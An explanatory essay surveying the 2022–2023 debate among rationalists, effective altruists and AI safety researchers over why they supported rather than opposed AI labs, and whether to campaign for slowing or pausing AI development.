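# Why the AI risk community did not oppose AI labs: the explanations offered in 2022 and 2023

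## The community, the companies and the essays

The AI risk community is a loose group of people who think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many are rationalists, who gathered around the discussion site LessWrong to practise clearer reasoning. Others came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, or from AI safety, the research field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. The three groups share forums, funders and friends, and many people belong to all of them.

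These people most fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the more capable systems that might follow it. They say nobody yet knows how to give such a system acceptable aims, a problem researchers call alignment. Their estimates of the danger vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, was among the more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that he would accept any strategy that gave "a significant chance of there being any survivors", but that even this was too difficult. He thought it was possible in principle, and that people could probably manage it with a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The philosopher Toby Ord was much less pessimistic and put the risk of extinction at about 10%.

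Members of the community worked at the companies building AGI, funded them and helped to found them. These companies, the AI labs, were chiefly DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One might expect people who believe even the lower figure to regard the labs roughly as pacifists regard arms manufacturers. In 2022 and 2023 several writers, most of them insiders, asked how the community had come to support the labs and whether it made sense to do so.

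### How the labs began

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, told the founding history of all three labs in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022). He wanted to show that people worried about AI safety had started the best AI companies, and had done so for safety reasons.

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and was a very early proponent of AI safety. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that as superintelligence comes near, the best thing might be to stop pushing performance and have the world's greatest minds examine the systems in minute detail. Alexander guessed that the founders hoped to gather the AI talent in one place under careful leaders, who could then double-check everything without pressure from competitors. He was unsure whether this ideal still had any influence,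 since Google, DeepMind's owner, had been taking away its autonomy.

Alexander found OpenAI harder to explain. The press had presented it as Elon Musk's new company for making sure that AI did not destroy the world, and its founding statement dwelt on AI's possible harms as well as its benefits. But its founders could hardly claim to be avoiding a race, because by starting a second company they had probably begun one with DeepMind. Alexander admitted that he had not worked out what they were thinking. He considered an argument from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, based on the risk from asteroids, and compared it with Ord's figures. These put the risk per century at 0.0001% for an extinction-level impact and 10% for AI, which makes AI the larger danger by a factor of 100,000. The argument could be read more charitably as being about engineered plagues or nuclear war. Altman had also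 worried that the rich would use AI to replace all labour and keep the gains, and OpenAI's original form as a nonprofit offered some protection against that. Alexander thought Musk's involvement could be explained by his acting on impulse and later regretting it.

Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which they advertised as even more safety-conscious. It raised $580 million. According to Alexander, most of that came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed the pitch. Well-informed people already disagreed about whether Anthropic had become like the other labs, and Alexander thought it probably would eventually if it hadn't yet.

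This blogger's sketch infers motives largely from founders' public statements, which the founders had commercial reasons to make reassuring. It is more reliable about the community's involvement in AI companies. Members not only declined to fight these companies but, as Alexander put it, "keep creating them and leading investment in them".

### The fossil fuel comparison

Alexander opened his essay with an analogy to show how odd this looked. He imagined a "broader fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmental activists. Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do "fossil fuel safety", and everyone would go to the same parties. In his example, Greta Thunberg might tire of protesting and become a coal baron.

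The labels "capabilities" and "safety" come from AI. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, and safety research tries to keep them from causing harm. In 2022 the line between them was blurred, and two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capabilities companies. Alexander granted that this sounds superficially sensible, because designing aircraft and stopping them from crashing are complementary jobs, and he supposed that people at the labs saw their own work that way. His comparison with environmentalists and oil companies is a problem only for people who believe that misaligned AI could end the world, that nobody can yet align it, and that the best hope is to delay superintelligence until somebody can. A lot of people in AI safety believed this. For them the real situation was arguably stranger than the imaginary one, because people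 worried about AI risk had helped found AI companies, while environmentalists did not found Exxon.

By opposition, Alexander meant small social sanctions and political agitation for rules heavy enough to hamstring the industry. A social sanction might be glaring a little at a friend who takes a capabilities job, when one would normally ask about their cool new project. Whatever their merits, heavy rules have held industries back before, and he pointed to the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power. He ruled out anything violent or illegal as the quickest way to lose all support.

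### The essays

Most of the argument took place on LessWrong and related blogs. The LessWrong user lc started it in the spring of 2022 with *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* (2022). Another user, writing under the name of the agronomist Norman Borlaug, followed with *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* (2022). Alexander linked to both. Katja Grace, who had surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of their field, then wrote the longest treatment, *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), for the site AI Impacts. Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at the news site Vox, covered the question for the general press in *The case for slowing down AI* (2023).

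| Date | Author | Occasion | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2022 | lc | Surprise that people who expected catastrophe made no effort to dissuade DeepMind's researchers | The more one despairs of alignment, the more one should work on delay |
| July 2022 | Borlaug | Distress at how little time forecasters expected before AGI | Burdensome regulation could buy years |
| 8 August 2022 | Alexander | The question readers most often put to him about AI safety | Turning on the labs would cost much and gain little; regulation is worth exploring |
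| 22 December 2022 | Grace | Months of conversations in which people gave her reasons against slowing AI | Slowing AI is probably worth trying, and certainly worth serious thought |
| March 2023 | Samuel | The rush of new products, including Microsoft's AI-powered Bing | Slower progress would give society time to adapt |
| September 2023 | Several, in a forum debate | Growing calls for a pause | No agreed position |

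The essays had different aims. lc was advocating a plan, and argued by analogy with Israel's policy towards Iran. Israel has built missile defences that might stop an Iranian nuclear weapon, but it does not rely on them alone. It also presses allies for sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to get nuclear scientists to defect, because every day without an Iranian bomb is a gain even if Iran eventually gets one. In this analogy, alignment research corresponds to missile defence. Many LessWrong users thought AGI would be worse than an Iranian bomb, and some had nearly given up on alignment; three days earlier, Yudkowsky had published a post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy. lc reasoned that these people ought to be looking for ways to reach the researchers at DeepMind and talk them out of building AGI, but had gathered that the subject was close to taboo.

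lc had tried the method once, on EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that released large language models openly. After about an hour of polite argument in the group's chat channel, some members conceded that one of their technical posts had been a bad idea and that they had a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing cool results. lc thought the talk had helped but did not know. It is thin evidence in any case, since most of EleutherAI's people already believed in the danger, and commenters were quick to point out that DeepMind's researchers mostly did not. lc accepted this and answered that the approach would need tailoring to each lab.

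Borlaug wrote in anger and said so. The forecasting site Metaculus was then predicting AGI in about 13 years, and Borlaug knew of nobody working to slow capabilities research. Worse, 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser within effective altruism, had been recommending jobs at the labs until a month earlier. Borlaug proposed deliberately clumsy regulation: a government committee on "AI bias and public welfare" that would have to approve every new model, onerous ethics reviews for academic papers, and a publicity campaign about racist algorithms and lost jobs. Borlaug was confident because of what had happened in other fields, where a few thousand people turning up at council meetings had been enough to severely restrict house building.

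Campaigning on harms other than the one you actually fear is awkward, and a commenter warned that dragging AI into the culture war without having your own people in charge might well produce regulators who go after safety research. A year later Borlaug partly disowned the post, saying it had been written emotionally and without very careful thought. Borlaug still wanted to slow AI, but now proposed more orthodox measures. New systems would have to be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can tell how they reach their outputs, and would have to pass safety benchmarks. Eventually there would be a hard cap on the computing power allowed in a training run, falling over time to offset improvements in algorithms.

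The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Borlaug's argument came with a Twitter thread by Kerry Vaughan that made the bluntest case against the labs in this exchange. Vaughan described safety as a race between people building AGI and people learning to align it. Alignment could probably be solved given enough time, Vaughan argued, but the labs exist to shorten that time. In Vaughan's view, a promise not to deploy a dangerous system does not answer this objection, because every paper a lab publishes and every researcher it trains makes it easier for another lab to build one. Vaughan concluded that the labs caused the field's fundamental problem, and was surprised that colleagues found this controversial.

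Most readers took Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* for a defence of restraint, and it does defend restraint towards the labs. He listed what the community gained from its alliance with them and called the argument for betrayal "pretty slim". He was much more open to government action and went through several forms it might take. He also complained that when he asked specialists in AI policy what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret. He later twice rejected the reading that he opposed slowing AI. In September 2022, after Grace had given an interview billed as a rebuttal of him, he replied that he had meant the essay as an overview of different opinions. By March 2023 people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI, and in *Open Thread 268* he asked them to stop. He explained that every few weeks someone had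 published an essay urging the community to slow AI, with no specifics, and everyone agreed but nothing happened. He had hoped to get the discussion past that stage, but people were now writing the same essay and giving him as the reason for the inaction. "I'm not against it," he wrote. His list of reasons is therefore better evidence of what people in the community were saying in 2022 than of what he believed.

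Grace wrote the fullest critique. She had no strong view on whether any particular scheme for slowing AI was good, but she objected that people answered "of course not" and then dropped the subject, when their first guess should have been "probably". She defined slowing AI broadly, to include reducing the general pace, shifting effort from dangerous work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. Slowing AI in this sense already had some respectable supporters under other names. Many people agreed that one should not actively speed AI up, and some planned for coordination later, but she thought efforts to slow it now were missing.

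She also pointed out a double standard in the community. The same people who thought it reasonable to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed the idea of persuading enough people not to build a dangerous one as wildly ambitious. She thought it far from obvious that persuasion was much harder than design.

Grace's essay usefully separates the arguments people would openly endorse from the motives she suspected. The arguments include three she took from Alexander: that less careful developers would win, that worldwide coordination looks hopeless, and that agitation would betray friends in the labs. She described the suspected motives as less endorsable, less altruistic or sillier. They included the hope of living to see the benefits of AI, discomfort with conflict, and fascination with working out how minds work. Anyone can check the arguments on their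 merits, but the evidence for the motives is Grace's impressions of the people she talked to. She conceded that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and twice acknowledged that a diagnosis of hers might be unfair.

Samuel was writing for people who had never heard of any of this. Her article opens in February 2023, three days after Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing, with an executive telling reporters that computers must be accountable to machines, then quickly correcting himself to "people". Her central comparison was with the pandemic, in a passage that HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* reproduces. Quarantine had slowed the virus so that hospitals could cope, and she argued that investment in safety would likewise slow AI, preventing a spike in progress that society could not absorb. Her argument required less belief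 than lc's or Yudkowsky's, because a reader could accept it without thinking extinction at all likely.

Within weeks an open letter signed by Musk and others called for a pause in AI development, and Samuel discussed it on the radio in WNYC's *Tech Leaders Say It's Time to Hit 'Pause' on AI*. Inside the community the demand was now more definite. A pause means not building more capable systems for a time, or until certain conditions are met. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the idea among forecasters, activists and people concerned with the long-term future. All of them thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether anyone could bring one about, and whether it would do more good than harm. They came closer to agreeing that a successful pause would require governments to ban models above some threshold, such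 as those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4.

Other members kept asking why the matter was not already settled. *Slowing down AI progress?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum from someone anxious about misaligned AI, asked what the movement's consensus was. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* was more critical. It argued that both communities should, by their own standards, have made a pause a top priority, and its author had heard surprisingly little about one. Alexander was still answering readers on the subject in the spring of 2026. Judging from *Open Thread 427*, some of them by then wanted details of a pause, and he pointed them to one published plan and promised another.

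## What was avoided, and whether it was a taboo

The AI risk community avoided only some of the activities lumped together in the complaint that it never tried to slow AI. Almost everyone agreed that people should not speed AI up, and Grace's list of measures began with not devoting your life, or millions of dollars, to advancing it. People applied this principle loosely, since the same circles had invested heavily in Anthropic.

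Slowing AI later also had respectable support. Developers would coordinate at some future point, for instance when one of them was about to deploy a dangerous system. Hassabis's idea of stopping to examine AI systems as superintelligence comes near is one example. It requires no immediate action from a lab and lets the lab decide when to stop.

The remaining option was slowing AI now, which Grace found missing. She thought people were uncomfortable with the plain phrase "slow down AI" and would consider examples of it only under another name. One such name was "differential progress", which means moving effort from riskier to safer research.

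Opposing the labs means acting against their wish to advance, whether by public criticism, discouraging recruits, protest or lobbying for binding limits. It often goes together with slowing AI, but either can happen without the other. In the essay that opens with *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander imagined rules under which only three big technology companies could research AGI, and only slowly and carefully. He expected the three companies to be delighted, because the rules would crush their smaller competitors, so AI would be slowed with the labs' help. Public criticism, meanwhile, can fail to delay a lab at all. The labs were free to ignore Kerry Vaughan's critical Twitter thread, for example. Borlaug's committee would have obstructed them, because it would have had the power to refuse each new model and they would have had to obey.

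### Mild measures and violent ones

Grace gave a mundane example of each kind of slowing she had in mind. The general pace would drop if funding for AI declined. Effort would move away from dangerous work if many people became worried about very large models and took their money and careers elsewhere. Some work would stop if researchers agreed that certain systems posed catastrophic risks and should not be built until they no longer did, which could mean never if a system was inherently unsafe. She deliberately included policies that aim at safety and cause delay only as a side effect. By that standard, requiring a model to pass a test before release counts as slowing AI. Including such policies makes her proposal easier to accept but weakens the claim that nobody was working on it.

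She went on to list eleven courses of action, most of which could be somebody's office job. They included the following:

- persuading researchers, funders and chip makers to stop advancing AI, or getting them to stop without persuading them, through negotiation, payment or public reproof
- warning the public with demonstrations, opinion pieces, television appearances and science fiction, so that general disapproval filters into job choices, lab policies and laws
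- organising the researchers who already suspect that their own work could kill everyone
- writing down precautions for labs to take in well-defined future situations, as biologists did for genetic engineering at the Asilomar Conference
- cutting the supply of computing power for AI through rules on chip production and trade
- changing how journals work, so that a journal could verify a result and announce that it exists without printing the details, while keeping a record of who got there first (Grace said the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues had arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany)

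Grace suspected that few people ever got as far as such a list. She thought that some people who heard "slow down AGI" pictured industrial sabotage or terrorism and understandably dropped the subject as soon as they could, while others pictured an implausibly utopian agreement among all the world's governments. This was a guess about what other people were thinking, but it has some indirect support. Alexander felt he had to exclude anything violent or illegal, even though the boldest suggestions in his passage were glaring at a friend and agitating for regulation.

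lc's comparison with Israel and Iran can't have helped. Israel's methods include sabotage, although lc was asking only for outreach and nonviolent resistance. One commenter observed that nonviolence is not the first thing that comes to mind when one thinks of Israel's resistance to Iran. Another pleaded with readers not to physically harm AI researchers, which would spread a lot of misery and probably achieve nothing good. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, reported that police had arrested a 20-year-old over an attack on Altman's San Francisco home in April 2026 and that, according to court documents, he was carrying a text about AI and "our impending extinction".

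Safety organisations have good reason to avoid anything that sounds like a call for violence, and they do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

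The same article disputes the idea that public campaigning leads to violence. Climate activists have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, yet oil executives have not faced the attacks one might have expected. Political organising may even give angry people an alternative to violence. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one comparison, and climate activists seldom say that a handful of named companies will kill everybody within a few years.

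### Was it a taboo?

lc's claim about the community went further than a complaint about priorities. People who had given their whole lives to preventing an AI catastrophe would, lc wrote, rather lie down and die than mount this sort of direct action. lc had learned informally that the very idea was "quasi-taboo". The post seems originally to have had "taboo", since early commenters quote it that way.

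This made no sense to lc, because the case for delay looked so ordinary. Delay might mean that Iran never got the bomb, or not in the lifetime of anyone now living in Israel. lc also addressed the worry that pressure might make the other side more determined, arguing that Iran was already developing weapons and DeepMind was already working towards AGI, so intervening was more likely to help than to make things worse.

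Readers found weaknesses in the analogy. One pointed out that Iran has a limited number of centrifuges and nuclear engineers, while AI has many researchers in neighbouring fields who could retrain, other labs that would hire anyone who left DeepMind and OpenAI, and plenty of chips. lc replied that very few organisations were really bringing AGI closer, and that they did it largely through insights they published, which persuasion might affect. But lc conceded that delaying tactics probably wouldn't work once few secrets remained and anyone with a few billion dollars could build AGI. Another reader cited the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose game-theoretic models predicted that sanctions would destroy the opposition to nuclear weapons inside Iran. This is a serious objection to lc's plan, which depended on winning over people inside the labs.

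lc had described the EleutherAI conversation so that critics would have a specific intervention to argue about. The setting was favourable. EleutherAI's chat server was full of rationalist jokes and had its own channel for alignment, and its members responded to lc's challenge with a standard post they kept for the purpose. Soon afterwards they began trying to use their language models for alignment research. However, the standard post had already alluded to this work, so they may well have done it anyway. lc wanted a proper institution to take over, one that could compare different approaches, talk to people more than once and help them find other careers.

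Commenters disagreed about whether there was a taboo. One said flatly that there was none and had discussed the idea with people on and off for five years. This commenter had argued against it for most of that time and had since come to support it, but wanted a well-coordinated group to carry it out after a lot of planning. If everyone who likes a risky idea is free to act alone, the person who most underestimates the danger will go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A second commenter had always thought the idea obvious, felt no inhibition about it, and was repeatedly surprised that it got so little discussion.

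Other commenters recognised what lc was describing. One felt an inhibition that was hard to put into words, and compared it to being asked by a shop clerk, very early in the Covid pandemic, why they were buying so many canned goods. Another described an unwritten rule against making enemies of powerful groups, which people strongly enforced but never discussed. As an example, this commenter cited the thread's top reply, which warned against treating capabilities researchers as enemies. lc conceded that the subject was not actually taboo, but wrote that bringing it up had met with "a lot of weird resistance".

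These accounts can all be true. People knew about the idea and discussed it in private, but some found it awkward to raise and hardly anyone wrote about it. When lc posted about it on LessWrong, lc knew of no earlier post there on the subject. Nobody punished lc for it. The post received nearly 650 points and mostly agreement, which made one commenter wonder whether the consensus against slowing AI had ever been real or whether people had just been signalling it to each other. The score may overstate support, because people who like a post are more likely to vote on it, but it is still hard to reconcile with a taboo in the strict sense.

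Eight months later, Grace agreed with lc about the "quasi-taboo". She noted that such a taboo would explain much of the silence but would itself need explaining. She suspected that people saw slowing AI as uncooperative and antisocial. She allowed that people in Washington, or in other conversations in Berkeley, might have a different experience.

In the comments on her essay, Andrew Critch, who had left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2017 to return to academia, made a similar complaint. He had been saying for years that ordinary people could understand the risk and were worth coordinating with, and on LessWrong this had felt "fraught to even suggest". Another commenter replied indignantly that the whole field of AI governance rests on the belief that outsiders can recognise the danger, and that nobody in the community finds this controversial. Both may have been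 reporting their experience accurately, since a group can agree with a general principle and still be unwelcoming to someone who wants to act on it.

People also had reasons for silence that they could have stated openly. According to Transformer, the field long preferred to deal privately with researchers, executives and policymakers because public attention might set off a race towards superintelligence. Some people had also discussed opposing the labs and were unconvinced. One LessWrong user remembered telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that it would be good to make capabilities work embarrassing, and thought he had replied that human psychology doesn't work that way. In a note added a year later to *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, Borlaug wrote that most people at the time had thought slowing AI was impossible or undesirable, for some good reasons and many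 that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

The inhibition, whatever it was, did not last. A LessWrong reviewer of Grace's essay, who had been very hesitant about an early draft, later judged that a large shift in strategy took place around the time she published it. The reviewer and many others adopted slowing AI as a goal. If the inhibition had been a real taboo, a couple of blog posts probably would not have ended it so quickly.

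### Wanting a pause and working for one

By the summer of 2023 the idea was public, but the effort behind it still looked small to its supporters. In *Am I taking crazy pills?*, Kyriacos (2023) asked the Effective Altruism Forum why its members were not pushing for an indefinite pause. It seemed to Kyriacos that many of them were content to let capabilities research continue at the current level of risk. When another user asked where this impression came from, Kyriacos cited the lack of discussion on the forum, on podcasts and on Twitter, the dismal success rate of grant applications for such work, and "vibe". The grant applications are the most interesting evidence, because a refusal deprives a campaign of money. But Kyriacos gave no figures, and funders reject many proposals for being weak.

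The most upvoted answer came from a user called Larks, who suspected that most members worried about extinction would press a button to pause AI worldwide. Larks wrote that wanting a pause is different from thinking that campaigning for it is the most efficient use of one's time. A doctor, for example, may want malaria gone but work on something else. The number of campaigners is therefore a poor measure of how many people want a pause.

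Zach Stein-Perlman agreed and put the rest down to "messy practical reasons". He said somebody had to find an intervention that would work and be worth more than whatever else its supporters could be doing. He also thought that a moderately successful campaign could easily do harm. A slowdown might cover only some countries, end too early, be easy to evade or fall mainly on the more careful labs, and he expected such a slowdown to be bad on balance. He preferred smaller successes that would lead towards global monitoring of computing power and compulsory testing of models for dangerous abilities. He asked for proposals more specific than "push for a pause", but added that others had already looked for them and failed.

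Kyriacos suspected him of rejecting any strategy that wasn't immediately perfect. Kyriacos thought a moderate success would show which methods worked, and campaigners could then scale them up. Neither could point to a case in which anyone had tried this with AI.

Other participants wondered whether a pause lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers respectable. One replied with a poll that found 51% in favour and 25% against. If the poll was right, members of the community were being more timid than public opinion required.

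Two months later Karnofsky (2023), one of the community's most influential members, described this gap in his own case in *We're Not Ready*. He was writing in a personal capacity, but he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given a lot of money to AI safety. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced systems soon and in roughly the current way. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. If everyone shared his views, governments would stop all general improvement of AI beyond the current state of the art, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and work on algorithms that could substitute for those chips. The pause would last until it was clear how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, and he thought it plausible that a series of such pauses should last decades.

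This demand is more drastic than anything in Alexander's essay, but Karnofsky had no settled view on whether to campaign for it. He doubted that a campaign would produce the pause he wanted. It might instead produce a temporary ban on large training runs that did not restrict chip production or work on algorithms. When the ban ended, progress could be extraordinarily fast and the international race more intense than before. Or the rules might have so many loopholes that people worried about AI obeyed them and left AI development to everyone else.

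He thought an American law against training runs above the current scale would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement, because of the signal it would send. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both opinions with little confidence. He did think somebody should campaign, if only to learn whether the public would respond. He put his own time into responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits in advance to pause if its models become dangerous before its protections are ready. People who thought the danger was remote or manageable could support these policies too.

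Karnofsky disclosed at the start of his post that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Anthropic had just published a policy of the kind he was recommending. One reader, whose views were very close to those in the first half of the post, wondered how far these interests explained why Karnofsky favoured the companies' policies rather than an immediate pause.

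### Explaining a view and refuting it

The reader was right to ask, but the answer would not settle whether Karnofsky was mistaken. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to treat an account of why someone holds a belief as evidence that the belief is false. His argument that a partial pause could backfire is convenient for a man whose family owns part of an AI company, but he may sincerely believe it, and it may be correct. Whether it is correct depends on such things as how many chips would pile up during a ban and how far better algorithms could replace larger training runs. The argument also doesn't depend on Karnofsky, since Stein-Perlman had made much the same one in August.

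Karnofsky's circumstances matter when he offers a judgement without much argument. When he says that one imaginable pause is probably good and another bad, and that he could easily change his mind, he is mostly asking the reader to trust him, and his financial interest is a fair reason to trust him somewhat less. By the same reasoning, he deserves extra credit for saying that the world should stop building more capable AI, because stopping would cost his family a great deal of money.

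Grace's list also includes less flattering motives, such as disliking conflict or having friends at DeepMind. If these led people in the community to avoid slowing AI, that would help explain why they examined the arguments so little, but they might still have been right that a campaign against the labs would fail.

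## Fear of losing allies in the labs

The AI risk community had friends in the labs and benefited a good deal from them. Alexander argued for restraint partly because opposing the labs would put those friendships and benefits at risk. He made the argument under the heading "Cooperate / Defect?", a reference to game theory, where to defect is to break a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain. He saw a sort of alliance between the companies and the people working on alignment, and asked whether the community should keep it or turn on the companies when they least expected it.

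His reasons for keeping it amount to four premises:

1. The labs fund their safety teams well and let them work with the latest models, because the labs like safety. They might stop if safety people declared war on them.
2. Safety research needs AI researchers, and most of those not already in it are students, academics or people on open-source projects. They felt neutral or positive about safety in 2022. A campaign against AI research might make them see safety people as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life.
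3. The labs might help with stopgaps. Alexander knew of a team trying to get them to agree on a policy for publishing dangerous results, and they were hearing it out. They might also help to draft regulation, and other friendly labs might join Hassabis if he slowed DeepMind down near the end.
4. Shame works best on companies that can feel it. In 2022 those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a campaign would do the most damage to the labs that listened to the community.

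The first three premises are about what the community itself might lose, and Alexander wrote only that "maybe" it would lose these things. The last premise leads to a separate worry, that less careful companies would then win.

It isn't obvious why a lab would respond to outside critics by cutting its own safety team. The team is useful to the company, since a model that ignores instructions or insults customers is hard to sell. A lab could more easily retaliate against outsiders by refusing them early access to models or ignoring their advice on regulation. The worry about recruits seems more serious. A graduate student who had just read that AI research ought to stop might not distinguish the protester who wrote it from the safety researcher down the corridor, especially if the two were friends.

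Alexander also switched to a more extreme proposal partway through his essay. He began with glaring at a friend and agitating for regulation, but the drawbacks he listed here were those of declaring war and trying "as hard as possible to prevent AI research". They would presumably be smaller for someone who only wants a law on testing models.

### Making enemies of researchers

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, wrote the top reply to lc's post. He imagined a believer in AI doom cursing a capabilities researcher for hastening the apocalypse and demanding that they join the fight against knowledge and progress. The researcher would curse back. Worse, they would think they had now heard the argument and that it was stupid, so they would be likely to ignore the next person, even one with a much better version of it.

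Byrnes wanted safety people to treat capabilities researchers as future allies and win them over gently. If he could have stopped the top AGI researchers by magic, he might have done so, at least until safety research had got further, but he thought actually trying to make them stop was very different. He preferred to write good explanations, argue in good faith when the subject came up, and do research that might make the case for doom more rigorous, if doom really was likely. He pointed out that some reasonable people had followed all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10%. He objected to sabotage in particular because movements that sabotage their enemies attract people who enjoy it, and he saw essentially no overlap between those people and the ones the cause needed.

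Others in the thread also worried about alienating people. One commenter, who had grown up around cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), wrote that dozens of brilliant and passionate people had argued for it, had only made it look weirder, and had then blamed the public's stupidity. Another thought that even the name "effective altruism" put people off, because it implies that everyone else's altruism is ineffective, and suggested "Different Altruism". This commenter argued that a movement may never reach critical mass if it makes every AI researcher slightly more defensive. A third recalled how Protestants and Catholics had fought although they agreed on so much.

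The fear appeared outside this thread too. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, a forum post in favour of postponement, begins its list of counterarguments with one from someone called Daniel, who thought that calling for postponement would alienate the AI community from the safety community and so reduce the chances of achieving safety at all. The fear also affected what people said in public. According to the thread reproduced in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, a number of people in AI safety basically agreed with Kerry Vaughan that the labs caused the field's main problem, but thought Vaughan shouldn't say so, or at least that prominent effective altruists shouldn't.

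Byrnes's warning seems sound as advice on how to talk to people, and following it has few drawbacks. lc had more or less followed it when talking to EleutherAI's members. Byrnes thought this had probably gone well because the members already believed in the danger, and lc confirmed choosing that approach for that reason.

But Byrnes also made a stronger claim, which Grace quotes. He expected an attempt to slow AGI research through regulation to fail, because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Researchers may resent a law against their work however politely its supporters ask for it.

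Nobody had much evidence about how researchers would react. A commenter told lc that accusing DeepMind's staff of speeding up everyone's death would go badly. Someone in the thread replied that people only get really angry at a curious idea if they think it might be true. This theory is comforting for activists because they can take every hostile reaction as a sign of progress.

### Witnesses from the industry

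The commenter who told lc that there was no taboo had for years argued against slowing AI, mainly because of an analogy with oil. Governments find it very hard to limit fossil fuel emissions even though climate scientists are nearly unanimous about the long-term harm. The commenter thought AGI was like a world without climate scientists, where the only acknowledged experts on the subject were petroleum engineers and oil executives, because most people with recognised expertise in AGI worked on building it.

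One remedy would be to set up a separate field of AI risk studies, but the commenter thought convincing people in the industry would be even better. Governments would then have more reason to act than they do on climate change, the commenter argued, because the warning would come from AI's own engineers, whereas climate scientists are not part of the industry they warn about. The commenter concluded that people should avoid antagonising the AI industry and so should not call for bans, "at least not yet".

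The commenter gave two reasons for changing their mind. First, they thought time was running out, because their median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030. Second, they no longer counted on a ban getting easier as AGI came closer. They had assumed that impressive demonstrations and "warning shots", meaning accidents that frighten people without wiping them out, would alert everyone to the danger.

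Both reasons concern timing, so they don't refute the claim that engineers make the best witnesses against their own industry. Later events partly supported that claim. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and began warning the public about the technology. Newspapers around the world covered his warnings because of his reputation. At the end of that month the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An oil executive giving a similar warning about oil would have been a clear example of what the commenter meant.

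The executives kept building AI, however, which made their warnings easy to disbelieve. Ordinary employees had less freedom to speak out. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and the company dropped the practice. Until then, the people best placed to be the commenter's witnesses could have lost a lot of money by speaking out, whether or not outsiders had antagonised their employer.

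### Grace's replies

Grace objected to the idea that safety people would be betraying an alliance by pushing for caution. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, she argued, and many of them agree that AI might do so. Pushing for caution is therefore a way of cooperating with them, because it gives them something they want.

Her evidence was her own 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%, and about half of respondents were more pessimistic than she was. She asked how any responsible person could be confident that AI was safe when the typical researcher gave that estimate. She acknowledged that her point would be less simple if the people building AI were confident they wouldn't destroy the world and she merely disagreed with them.

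The range comes from differences in the questions' wording, and the outcome included permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction. Grace and her colleagues reproduced the 2022 result when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The medians were again 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. However, most of the researchers invited to either survey did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer.

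The figures support Grace's claim about researchers' fear better than her claim about their caution. Respondents to the later survey broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might accept a 5% risk, or might think a slowdown wouldn't reduce it. Both surveys went to people who had published at leading conferences, many of them academics, so they are weak evidence about the staff of OpenAI, who had chosen to work there.

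She also argued on moral grounds that AI researchers have no right to endanger the world, so asking them to move more carefully takes away nothing they were entitled to. She found the supposed cooperation oddly one-sided, since the safety people were afraid to say what they wanted while the capabilities people went ahead and built dangerous AI. She thought this might be a natural result of who had the power, but that nobody should then call it cooperation. In her view, if anyone deserved to be called a defector, it was whoever built machines that might plausibly destroy the world, or stood by while it happened.

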